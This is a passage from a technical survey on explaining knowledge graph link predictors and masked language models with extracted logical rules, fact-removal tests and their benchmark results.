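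They also counted queries in an experiment on a table of 101 animals, whose complete envelope has 141 rules. With a permitted error of 1%, the program found 24 rules using 59,852 queries. At 0.1% it found 38 rules using about 1 million queries, and at 0.01% it found 95 using about 53 million. At a millisecond per query, the last run would take almost 15 hours. Each query had the form "does A imply B?", which a program can look up in a table, but for a neural network each one would require a separate search.

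### Pronouns for nurses and footballers

Blum and colleagues extracted rules from four language models that fill in missing words: a smaller and a larger version of both BERT and RoBERTa. The test sentences gave a person's period of birth, continent and occupation but left out the pronoun, as in "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer." Each description used 26 true-or-false statements: five for periods, nine for continents, ten for occupations and two for genders. The program counted a description as accepted if the pronoun to which the model gave the higher probability matched the gender in the description. It made at most 50, 100 or 200 equivalence queries per run, each simulated with a batch of random descriptions. They repeated every run ten times.

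With 200 queries, all ten runs on all four models produced these five rules:

- nurse ∧ male ⇒ false
- priest ∧ female ⇒ false
- mathematician ∧ female ⇒ false
- footballer ∧ female ⇒ false
- banker ∧ female ⇒ false

The last one, for example, means that the model does not choose "she" for a banker, whatever the period or continent. Blum and colleagues had picked the ten occupations because an earlier test showed a clear gender bias for them, so finding bias was expected. The rules also show that place and period made little difference. With 100 queries, only one rule that appeared in at least seven of the ten runs included place or period. That rule, extracted from RoBERTa-large, was that male singers were born before 1875.

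A run took between 70 minutes and almost 16 hours, which is long for such a small vocabulary. A description contains at most one period, one continent and one occupation, so there are no more than 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 different sentences, counting "unknown" as a value. A program could have queried each model with all of them. Query learning would be more useful with dozens of attributes, where a complete list is impossible, but the experiment did not test this.

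Blum and colleagues published a journal version in 2024. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) also used queries to explain language models, but extracted automata instead of Horn rules.

The statement "female" also shows how a richer vocabulary can get around the limits of Horn rules. It serves as "not male", but a rule may use it freely because it is a separate statement. Blum and colleagues generalise this in their hardness proof by giving every statement an opposite. With these opposites, "a or b" becomes the Horn rule not-a ∧ not-b ⇒ false. Exactly one statement in each pair must still be true, and Horn rules can forbid both from being true but can't require that at least one is.

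### Who follows Anna?

Betz and colleagues devised a small graph to show how a link predictor can use absent facts. The graph describes 100 students walking through a zoo in a circle, each following exactly one other student, and every student has a link to the zoo. The researchers removed the fact follows(Bobby, Anna), trained several models on the rest, and then tested whether the models could predict who follows Anna and whom Bobby follows. They averaged the results over ten training runs.

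| Model | MRR |
|---|---|
| random order | about 0.02 |
| ComplEx | 0.02 |
| AnyBURL's rules, combined by a regression | 0.03 |
| A\*Net | 0.97–0.98 |
| NBFNet | 1.00 |

The graph contains no facts that the rules could use to single out Bobby. He visits the zoo and somebody follows him, but the same is true of almost everyone else. He is the only student who doesn't follow anybody yet, but the graph does not contain that fact. The networks evidently rank him first by lowering everyone else's score. In each round of message passing, a student receives a message from the person they follow, so the network can detect that the student already follows someone.

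When Betz and colleagues retrained the networks on a graph changed so that Bobby followed another random student, the networks' MRR collapsed. When they instead gave the rule-based model one extra yes/no input recording whether the candidate already follows somebody, its MRR rose to 1.00.

### One hypernym each

The same pattern occurs in WN18RR. A hypernym is a broader term, as "colour" is for "red", and in this dataset no word sense has more than one. A candidate that already has a hypernym in the training graph therefore can't be the answer to a test query such as hypernym(?, colour). Written with a negated head, the pattern is

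hypernym(x, z) ∧ y ≠ z ⇒ ¬hypernym(x, y).

(Betz and colleagues' printed version omits y ≠ z, so it would also forbid the recorded hypernym.)

Queries of this kind account for most of the difference in accuracy. NBFNet's MRR on them is 0.274, compared with 0.129 for the rules. Over all queries, NBFNet's MRR is 0.551 and the rules' is 0.504. If the rules matched NBFNet on these queries alone, their overall MRR would be 0.533, which would close more than 60% of the gap.

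To test whether the networks use the pattern, Betz and colleagues added facts to the graph without retraining. For each of the 1,251 hypernym facts in the test set, they added a different, randomly chosen hypernym for the same subject and scored the original fact again. As a control, they added a random fact with the same subject but another relation.

| Network | Mean score before | With another hypernym | With a random fact |
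|---|---|---|---|
| NBFNet | 2.39 | −1.47 | 1.75 |
| A\*Net | 3.53 | 0.64 | 2.85 |

Conversely, deleting a word's recorded hypernym raised NBFNet's mean score for invented facts about that word by 2.70, while deleting a random fact about the same word raised it by only 0.41.

With a cut-off of zero, a fact with NBFNet's average scores changes from true to false because another fact was added to the graph. No monotonic set of rules can reproduce this, even with longer bodies, more constants or a better miner, because added facts never make such a set withdraw a conclusion. The extraction methods for monotonic networks avoid the problem only because those networks cannot behave this way.

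A surrogate with negative weights can reproduce it if given the right input. Betz and colleagues gave the rule-based model an existence feature, a yes/no input that records whether the subject already has another hypernym. Training assigned this feature a large negative weight.

| Model | MRR overall | MRR for hypernym(?, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.504 | 0.129 |
| Rules and one existence feature | 0.525 | 0.238 |
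| Rules and all existence features | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| NBFNet | 0.551 | 0.274 |

A single feature closes 45% of the overall gap. These figures measure accuracy, so they do not show that the extended model makes the same predictions as NBFNet on individual facts. The evidence that NBFNet itself uses the pattern comes from adding and deleting hypernyms.

### A pattern that exists only in the benchmark

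On FB15k-237 the networks learned that two entities with a direct link between them are unlikely to have a second one. This is false both in the training data and in the world, where many people live in the city where they were born. But to remove mirrored facts, the benchmark's test set leaves out every pair of entities that a training fact already links. A model that lowers the score of every candidate directly linked to the source therefore has a large advantage in the test.

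The networks seem to learn this behavior from a training setting called remove-one-hop. When the program trains a network on a true fact, it temporarily deletes all other direct links between the two entities. Correct answers therefore never have a direct link to the source during training, and the network may learn to treat such a link as a sign that a candidate is wrong.

Betz and colleagues show the effect on another small graph, where a professor answered every student known to have asked a question. Anna asked one and Bernd did not. The rules, ComplEx and both networks run without the setting predicted that the professor answered Anna. With the setting, NBFNet ranked Bernd above Anna in all ten training runs, contrary to the obvious rule asked(x, y) ⇒ answered(y, x).

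Two further tests on FB15k-237 support this account. One removes from the ranking every candidate already linked to the source. The other adds a random link between the source and the correct answer, which ought to reveal the answer.

| Model | MRR | Without linked candidates | With a link to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.360 | 0.385 | (not tested) |
| NBFNet with remove-one-hop | 0.416 | 0.417 | 0.287 |
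| NBFNet without remove-one-hop | 0.371 | 0.415 | 0.454 |

Removing linked candidates makes almost no difference to the standard NBFNet, which apparently ranks them low anyway. With those candidates removed, the version without the setting has nearly the same MRR as the standard one. The added link helps the version without the setting, as expected, but hurts the standard one.

An explanation of NBFNet should include this pattern, even though it is an artefact. Anyone planning to use the network on real data would want to know that recording Ana's birthplace as Lisbon may lower its score for her living there.

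### A relation for "judged false"

The obvious repair is to give the miner a separate relation for facts that the predictor rejects, like the twins in propositional logic or Galárraga's ¬speaksᶠ(x, y). For the pattern on FB15k-237 this works. A rule such as

bornIn(x, y) ⇒ ¬livesInᶠ(x, y)

is a Horn rule with one condition, short enough even for the rule language of 2015. It takes one rule for each pair of relations, up to 237 × 236 = 55,932 for links that point in the same direction, because a Horn rule can't say "any relation".

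Finding these rules would also require examples of directly linked pairs. Surrogates usually learn what the predictor rejects from randomly corrupted facts, which rarely include such pairs. An average entity in FB15k-237 has about 37 links among 14,541 entities, so fewer than three in a thousand random replacements would be directly linked to it. The program would have to select linked pairs deliberately to test the predictor on them.

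The WN18RR pattern is harder. Without the inequality, the rule would be

hypernym(x, z) ⇒ ¬hypernymᶠ(x, y).

The variable y does not occur in the body, so the rule is not safe, and z occurs only once, so it is not closed. AMIE's normal settings exclude it on both counts. A path that continues from z can reject particular candidates, as in

hypernym(x, z) ∧ hypernym(z, y) ⇒ ¬hypernymᶠ(x, y),

which states that the hypernym of a word's hypernym is not itself a hypernym of the word. But such rules reach only entities that have some connection with z, whereas the pattern excludes every entity in the graph except z.

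With constants, the miner can state the pattern piece by piece:

hypernym(x, colour) ⇒ ¬hypernymᶠ(x, animal).

This takes one rule for each ordered pair of entities. If only 1,000 word senses served as hypernyms, that would mean 999,000 rules, and with all 40,559 entities it would mean about 1.6 billion. The miner would discard nearly all of them. Galárraga's minimum is two correct predictions, so the labelled examples would have to include two different colours that the program had randomly paired with "animal".

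The ban on unsafe rules matters less for explaining predictions than for completing a graph. A rule that predicts new facts must specify y, but a surrogate is given the candidate fact, including y, and only has to classify it. A miner for surrogates could therefore allow the general rule, whose body is essentially the existence feature.

Even then, the rules would be monotonic. Suppose a positive rule implies that the predictor accepts hypernym(red, colour), and the graph then gains another hypernym for "red". The general rule now implies that the predictor rejects the fact, but the earlier conclusion remains, so the surrogate derives both verdicts. Resolving the conflict requires something outside the Horn rules, such as Galárraga's regression weights or a convention that rejection takes precedence.

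### Rules with exceptions

A more direct extension allows "not" in the body. Gad-Elrab (2021), in *Explainable Methods for Knowledge Graph Refinement and Exploration via Symbolic Reasoning*, describes a method called ExRuL that adds exceptions to existing Horn rules. One of its examples is

isMarriedTo(x, y) ∧ livesIn(x, z) ∧ not researcher(y) ⇒ livesIn(y, z),

or in words: married people live in the same place, unless one of them is a researcher. Here "not" means that the graph doesn't contain the fact.

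ExRuL divides the cases in which a Horn rule's body holds into those where the graph also contains the head and those where it doesn't. It looks for conditions that are true in some of the cases without the head and in none of the cases with it, and adds one of them to the rule as an exception. To choose which one, it also considers the reverse rule, in which the exception becomes a normal condition and the head is replaced by a separate relation for the opposite conclusion, such as not_livesIn for livesIn. It can measure each revised rule on a graph that already includes other rules' predictions, so that the exceptions don't contradict those predictions.

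Gad-Elrab tested the method on YAGO and on film data from IMDB. In a simplified version with one variable per rule, exceptions raised average confidence by about 11% on YAGO and 3.5% on IMDB, while coverage fell by 13% and 4%. The thousand best revised rules for YAGO made 891,007 predictions, down from 924,591 before revision. A manual check of 259 of the removed predictions found that 74.3% were false, so the exceptions removed mostly errors but apparently also some true facts.

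With two or more variables, the search is much larger because an exception can concern any variable or pair of variables. The 100 top rules had on average 1,600 candidate exceptions each on YAGO and 10,900 on IMDB. ExRuL kept the running time to minutes by adding only one exception to each rule. Some of the exceptions it chose look accidental. For example, under one revised rule, the parents of a country's politicians are politicians there too, unless they were vice-president of Mexico.

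These rules describe the graph, not a predictor, but the method could be applied to a predictor's outputs. It might work better there, since an explicit "no" is clearer evidence for an exception than a missing fact. The WN18RR pattern would still need special treatment. The subject of every recorded hypernym fact "already has a hypernym", because that fact itself provides one, so ExRuL would not accept this condition as an exception. Betz and colleagues' feature avoids the problem by counting only other facts.

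Existence features take far less computation. Each candidate fact has four per relation, which record whether its subject or object already occurs as the subject or object of that relation. This makes 44 features on WN18RR and 948 on FB15k-237, and each takes a single look-up. But they cover only the simplest conditions, and Betz and colleagues think it plausible that the networks have also learned negative patterns involving several relations or longer paths.

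### Negative literals for a simplified network

In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (August 2026), Cavalcante and Rocha extracted rules with negative conditions from a simplified kind of graph neural network. The network assigns nodes to classes, such as papers to research fields, and does not predict links. It mixes each node's features with those of nodes up to two links away and applies a linear formula to the result.

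Because the formula is linear, a program can quickly find a minimal set of features that guarantees the predicted class even if other features disappear. When the model classifies a paper, these features are words in that paper or in papers up to two links away. Cavalcante and Rocha then train a decision tree on yes/no questions such as "does this word, one link away, belong to the minimal set?". Each route through the tree becomes a rule, in which each "no" is a negated condition. They compared the method with LogicXGNN, which also derives rules from a decision tree.

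| Dataset | Fidelity | Rules | Mean conditions per rule | LogicXGNN's fidelity | LogicXGNN's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 8.05 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 9.49 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 4.21 | 69.7% | 153 |

The rule lists are short enough to read, and on Cora the ten most widely applicable rules cover 79.8% of the papers. But a negated condition means only that a word is outside the minimal set, and the word may still appear in the neighbourhood. These sets contain 67 items on average on Cora and 629 on PubMed. To apply the rules to a new paper, a reader must first run the network and compute the paper's minimal set.

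This also casts doubt on the fidelity figures, because the program computes the minimal set for the class the network predicted, so the tree's inputs already depend on the answer the tree is supposed to reproduce. A fairer test would describe each paper only by the words in its neighbourhood. Cavalcante and Rocha also did not try a version without negated conditions, so their results don't show how much of the fidelity comes from negation.

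## 2022 to 2026: testing explanations by removing facts

Adding and deleting hypernyms revealed what NBFNet's scores depend on. Fidelity cannot do this, because it only compares outputs. Take a predictor that accepts speaks(x, Portuguese) exactly when the graph records that x went to school in Portugal. Of 100 people in the graph, 40 were born in Portugal and went to school there, and the other 60 did neither. Two rules then match the predictor on all 100 people:

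bornIn(x, Portugal) ⇒ speaks(x, Portuguese)
schooledIn(x, Portugal) ⇒ speaks(x, Portuguese)

Both rules have a fidelity of 100%, and a regression could give all the weight to either one or split it between them. But if a program deletes the 40 birthplaces and scores everyone again, the predictor still accepts all 40 people. If the program deletes the 40 school records instead, the predictor accepts nobody, so it relies on schooling, and the birthplace rule only matches its original decisions.

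Agreement across a whole benchmark also doesn't show that the rules and the embedding models use the same facts. Betz (2025), in *Symbolic Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, used AnyBURL's rules to generate 100 candidates for each query and had embedding models rank only those. The MRR rose in every case, for example from 0.347 to 0.352 for ComplEx on FB15k-237, so the rules evidently generate nearly all the answers that the embedding models rank highly.

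### Necessary and sufficient facts

An embedding model's scores stay fixed after training, so deleting a fact afterwards does not change them. To test an explanation, researchers therefore have to delete the facts it cites, retrain the model and measure how far the prediction falls in the ranking. To save time, they usually delete the facts cited for a whole batch of predictions and retrain once.

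Kelpie, which Rossi and colleagues published in 2022, looks for two kinds of explanation. As Wehner and colleagues describe it, a necessary explanation is the smallest set of training facts that makes the prediction false when they are removed and the model is retrained. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts that, when added to other entities, makes the model predict the same thing for them. For nationality(Ana, Portugal), the fact bornIn(Ana, Lisbon) would be sufficient if changing other people's birthplaces to Lisbon made the model predict that they are Portuguese too.

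Because retraining for every candidate set would take far too long, Kelpie creates a copy of the entity, called a mimic, that lacks the facts in question, and trains only the copy's vector. It selects the 10 to 30 most promising facts about the subject and combines up to four of them.

Lonardi and colleagues point out that a strict test of sufficiency would require training the model on the explanation alone, which hardly ever produces meaningful vectors. Kelpie instead tries the facts on only ten other entities, less than 0.1% of those in FB15k-237, and can transfer only facts about the subject of the prediction. If a graph places Paris in Île-de-France, Île-de-France in France and France in Europe, the three facts together explain why Paris is in Europe, but Kelpie can return only the first.

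A Horn rule means that its body is sufficient for its head, but removing the facts in the body tests whether they are necessary for the prediction. A prediction that survives the removal therefore does not refute the rule, because other facts may support the same prediction.

### Using rules to choose the fact

In *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022) used rules mined from the graph to decide which fact to delete. They ran AnyBURL for 100 seconds, allowing path rules with one or two conditions and one-condition rules with constants. For each prediction, their program finds the rule with the highest confidence that produces it and deletes the fact that matches the rule's body. If the body has two conditions, the program deletes one of the two matching facts at random. This takes about 0.05 seconds per prediction and needs no access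 to the model, whereas the competing methods used the model's vectors or gradients.

They tested 100 facts at a time that the model had ranked first for both the subject and the object query, and averaged the results over five runs. They also corrected the test, because the earlier procedure removed fewer known true answers from the rankings after the deletion than before it. On FB15k-237, this flaw alone lowered ComplEx's MRR from 1 to 0.756 without retraining, compared with 0.619 for an actual attack. The table gives the MRR after retraining under the corrected procedure, starting from 1 in every case. ConvE is an embedding model that scores facts with a small convolutional network.

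| Dataset and predictor | Nothing deleted | Random nearby fact | Fact chosen by a rule | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.244 | 0.237 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.817 | 0.814 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.822 | 0.817 |
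| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.775 | 0.777 |

On WN18RR, deleting one fact per prediction ruins most of the predictions, and rules found without using the model choose which fact to delete about as well as methods that use the model's internals. Many of these predictions follow from a fact with the same relation and its arguments swapped. For example, the model predicts relatedForm(breakable, break) because the graph contains relatedForm(break, breakable). On FB15k-237, retraining ComplEx without deleting anything produces about 80% of the drop seen when facts are deleted.

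In the 2025 thesis, Betz repeated the deletions for ComplEx on WN18RR with one kind of rule at a time:

| Rules that choose the fact | MRR after deletion |
|---|---|
| Path rules with one condition | 0.289 |
| One-condition rules with constants | 0.570 |
| Path rules with two conditions | 0.980 |
| Path rules with three or more conditions | 0.974 |

The longer paths had practically no effect, although AnyBURL's best predictions on this graph depend on them. Betz had suspected that embedding models cannot express such patterns. The experiment is only limited evidence for this, because deleting a fact from a longer path usually leaves the mirrored fact, which may be enough to keep the prediction ranked first. A fairer test would use only predictions that have no mirrored fact.

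### eXpath: do paths suffice?

eXpath, by Sun and colleagues, combines path rules with one-condition rules that name entities. To explain a prediction, it collects all chains of up to three links from the subject to the object and replaces the entities in between with variables. It then borrows Kelpie's mimics. One copy of the subject loses all its facts with the relation at that end of the chain, and one copy of the object loses those at the other end. eXpath keeps the chain only if the model's score falls in both cases, so the model has some influence on which path rules survive. Both kinds of rule also need a confidence of at least 10% and a head coverage of at least 1%.

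Each fact f then receives the score

1 − Πᵣ ( 1 − conf(r) · w(f, r) ),

where r runs over the rules that use the fact. Here conf(r) is the rule's confidence, reduced if it has few examples, and w(f, r) is a number from 0 to 1 for the fact's importance within the rule. A fact that serves two rules with confidences of 0.5 and 0.4, and is fully important to both, scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The explanation consists of the highest-scoring facts, up to four.

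Sun and colleagues tested 100 predictions from each of three models (ComplEx, ConvE and TransE) on each of four datasets. They retrained five times and measured the share of the original MRR that the predictions lost. The table averages their four-fact results over the three models. FB15k and WN18 are the older benchmarks that still contain mirrored pairs of relations.

| Dataset | Both kinds of rule | Path rules only | Rules with constants only |
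|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| WN18 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| WN18RR | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| All four | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Path rules alone do nearly as well as both kinds together on three of the four graphs. On the fourth, FB15k-237, rules with constants account for nearly all of the combined score, and for TransE they score slightly higher without path rules (0.276 against 0.270).

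The high figures on WN18 and WN18RR are weaker evidence about the rules than they seem. An average entity in WN18RR has only about four links, so deleting four facts can erase almost everything the graph records about a word, whichever rules choose them. The choice mattered more when the program could delete only one fact. In that setting, the loss for ConvE on WN18RR fell from 0.81 to 0.42 without path rules. Path rules here include those with a single condition, such as mirrored relations. Sun and colleagues do not separate the results by length, so the experiment does not show how much chains of two or three links contribute.

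Among methods that delete one fact, eXpath (0.494) and the 2022 AnyBURL method (0.492) are nearly tied on average. Data Poisoning, which follows the gradient of the model's score, reaches 0.450, and Kelpie reaches 0.376. CRIAGE, which estimates the effect of a deletion with a linear approximation, reaches only 0.085 on the two models it supports. When deleting four facts, eXpath reaches 0.663 and Kelpie 0.590, and eXpath takes 25.6 seconds per prediction, compared with 66.4 for Kelpie.

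Sun and colleagues also report 0.709 for a combination of eXpath and Kelpie that uses, for each prediction, whichever explanation did more damage after retraining. The combination can therefore never score below either method, and random variation would raise its score even if the two were equally good.

### KGEPrisma: rules from neighbouring vectors

KGEPrisma mines chains of links around the training facts whose vectors are closest to the prediction's. A chain may connect a fact's two entities, or start or end at only one of them, so the rules include conditions on x or y alone as well as paths. To find the chains that best separate these facts from corrupted ones, Wehner and colleagues tried three surrogates: an ensemble of decision trees, a linear regression and HSIC-Lasso, which can also detect non-linear relationships. The predictor affects the explanation only through its vectors,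 which determine the neighbouring facts and their weights. None of the surrogates is trained on its predictions.

For the removal test, Wehner and colleagues took 30 predictions that the model had ranked first, deleted every fact in their explanations and retrained the model. They repeated the experiment ten times. They used the two usual benchmarks and Kinship, a graph of family relations among 104 members of an Aboriginal Australian community. The table gives the MRR after retraining and, for KGEPrisma, the range over its three surrogates. It omits TransE on FB15k-237, where no method clearly beat random deletion.

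| Dataset and predictor | Nothing deleted | Random nearby path | AnyBURL | Kelpie | KGEPrisma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.00–0.34 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.11–0.41 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.05–0.15 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26–0.38 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.06 |
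| Kinship, TransE | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Kinship, DistMult | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Kinship, ConvE | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.72 |

KGEPrisma has the lowest or joint-lowest figure in six of the eight rows. Kelpie is far better for TransE on Kinship because it reliably finds the mirrored relations that TransE depends on there.

But the comparison does not control for the number of deleted facts, and the results omit how many each method deleted. In one example, DistMult predicts that an actor's net worth is in US dollars, and KGEPrisma's explanation uses six facts, covering three films and the currency of each film's budget. A random path on the same graph contains only two. An MRR that rounds to 0.00 means that the correct answers typically ranked below 200th, which could happen if the deletions left the model with little information about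 these entities. By Lonardi and colleagues' standard, a longer explanation never counts as better than a shorter one, however effective it is, so a fair comparison needs the number of facts each method deleted.

KGEPrisma can find longer paths where mirrored facts are missing. On WN18RR, for example, TransE predicts that "bacteria family" is a hypernym of the family Treponemataceae. AnyBURL, limited to two conditions, found no explanation, but KGEPrisma found a three-link path from the family up to its order, up again to its division, and then down to "bacteria family". Wehner and colleagues do not report how far this prediction fell when they deleted the path.

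On Kinship, KGEPrisma was about 50 to 200 times faster than Kelpie and 10 to 20 times faster than the AnyBURL method, which spends a preset time learning rules. But KGEPrisma looked only at single links in this test. With longer chains, it slows down considerably for entities with many links.

### Noise and redundant evidence

Retraining changes some predictions even when the data stay the same. In Wehner and colleagues' experiments, DistMult's MRR on Kinship fell from 1 to 0.64 after retraining without any deletion. The drop is probably due in part to how researchers choose the predictions. Training starts from random vectors, so a model ranks some correct answers first partly by luck. If a test includes only answers that ranked first, a second training run will tend to rank them lower. A result therefore means little without a comparison to retraining on unchanged data, which Sun and colleagues'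 tables lack.

Redundant facts cause the opposite error, because removing a fact the model used may not change its prediction. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt give the example of Miyuki Sawashiro, whose Japanese nationality follows from her birth in Tokyo. The graph also records that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor, and either fact alone could support the prediction.

Sun and colleagues found similar cases on FB15k. ComplEx predicts that Jonathan Pryce acted in the third *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. Deleting the link from that film to its prequel had no effect because the reverse link, from prequel to sequel, remained. Deleting four facts chosen by eXpath almost completely removed the prediction. In another case, the rule that anime films come from Japan had a confidence of 0.85, yet deleting the fact that *Porco Rosso* is anime did not change ConvE's prediction of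 the film's country. ConvE may ignore the genre, or it may have used a second fact that appears to record the same genre in the other direction.

Such cases seem to be common on densely linked graphs. Lonardi and colleagues took 50 facts that ComplEx had ranked first on FB15k-237 and deleted the facts that each explanation method marked as necessary. Kelpie removed an average of 3.92 facts per prediction, and 36 of the 50 predictions still ranked first. The AnyBURL method removed one fact per prediction, and 43 still ranked first. Noise was probably small, since 48 still ranked first after CRIAGE's deletions.

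### What rules add to a list of facts

Even a large fall in rank shows only that a fact matters, without showing which rule connects it to the prediction. Sawashiro's birthplace fits at least two:

bornIn(x, z) ∧ inCountry(z, y) ⇒ nationality(x, y)
bornIn(x, Tokyo) ⇒ nationality(x, Japan)

Deleting bornIn(Sawashiro, Tokyo) removes the support for both rules. eXpath's comparison of rule types therefore shows which rules are good at choosing facts, but the model may combine those facts in some other way. Deleting inCountry(Tokyo, Japan) would distinguish the two rules, because only the path rule needs it, but the effect might be hard to see. Sun and colleagues found that deleting facts about an entity with very many links has little effect, presumably because hundreds of other facts also shape its vector.

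A list of facts also explains only one prediction. The tests above cover 30 to 100 predictions at a time, each with its own explanation, and nearly all of these predictions are answers that the model ranked first. The tests cannot show whether a predictor treats a relation as transitive or tends to label authors as male, which are the kinds of questions Galárraga wants rules to answer. A rule applies to everyone who meets its condition, so a developer can look for counterexamples among people outside the original explanation.

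Rules can also make a cited fact intelligible. In one of Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt's examples, the model predicts that cheese contains carbohydrate, and the explanation is that milk does. The rule behind it,

nutrient(Milk, y) ⇒ nutrient(Cheese, y),

has a confidence of 0.86 and supplies the missing connection. That confidence describes the graph, however, so the rule could be true of the data without being the reason for the model's prediction.

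Surrogate rules and removal tests could make up for each other's weaknesses. A researcher could mine a rule from the predictor's outputs, draw a random sample of the predictions it covers, delete the facts that match the rule's body, and retrain the predictor. The controls would be retraining after deleting equally many other facts about the same entities and retraining with nothing deleted. If the predictions fell much further than in both controls, the predictor would probably rely on the rule's conditions in general. If they did not, redundant facts might explain why, and the researcher would have to delete those too.
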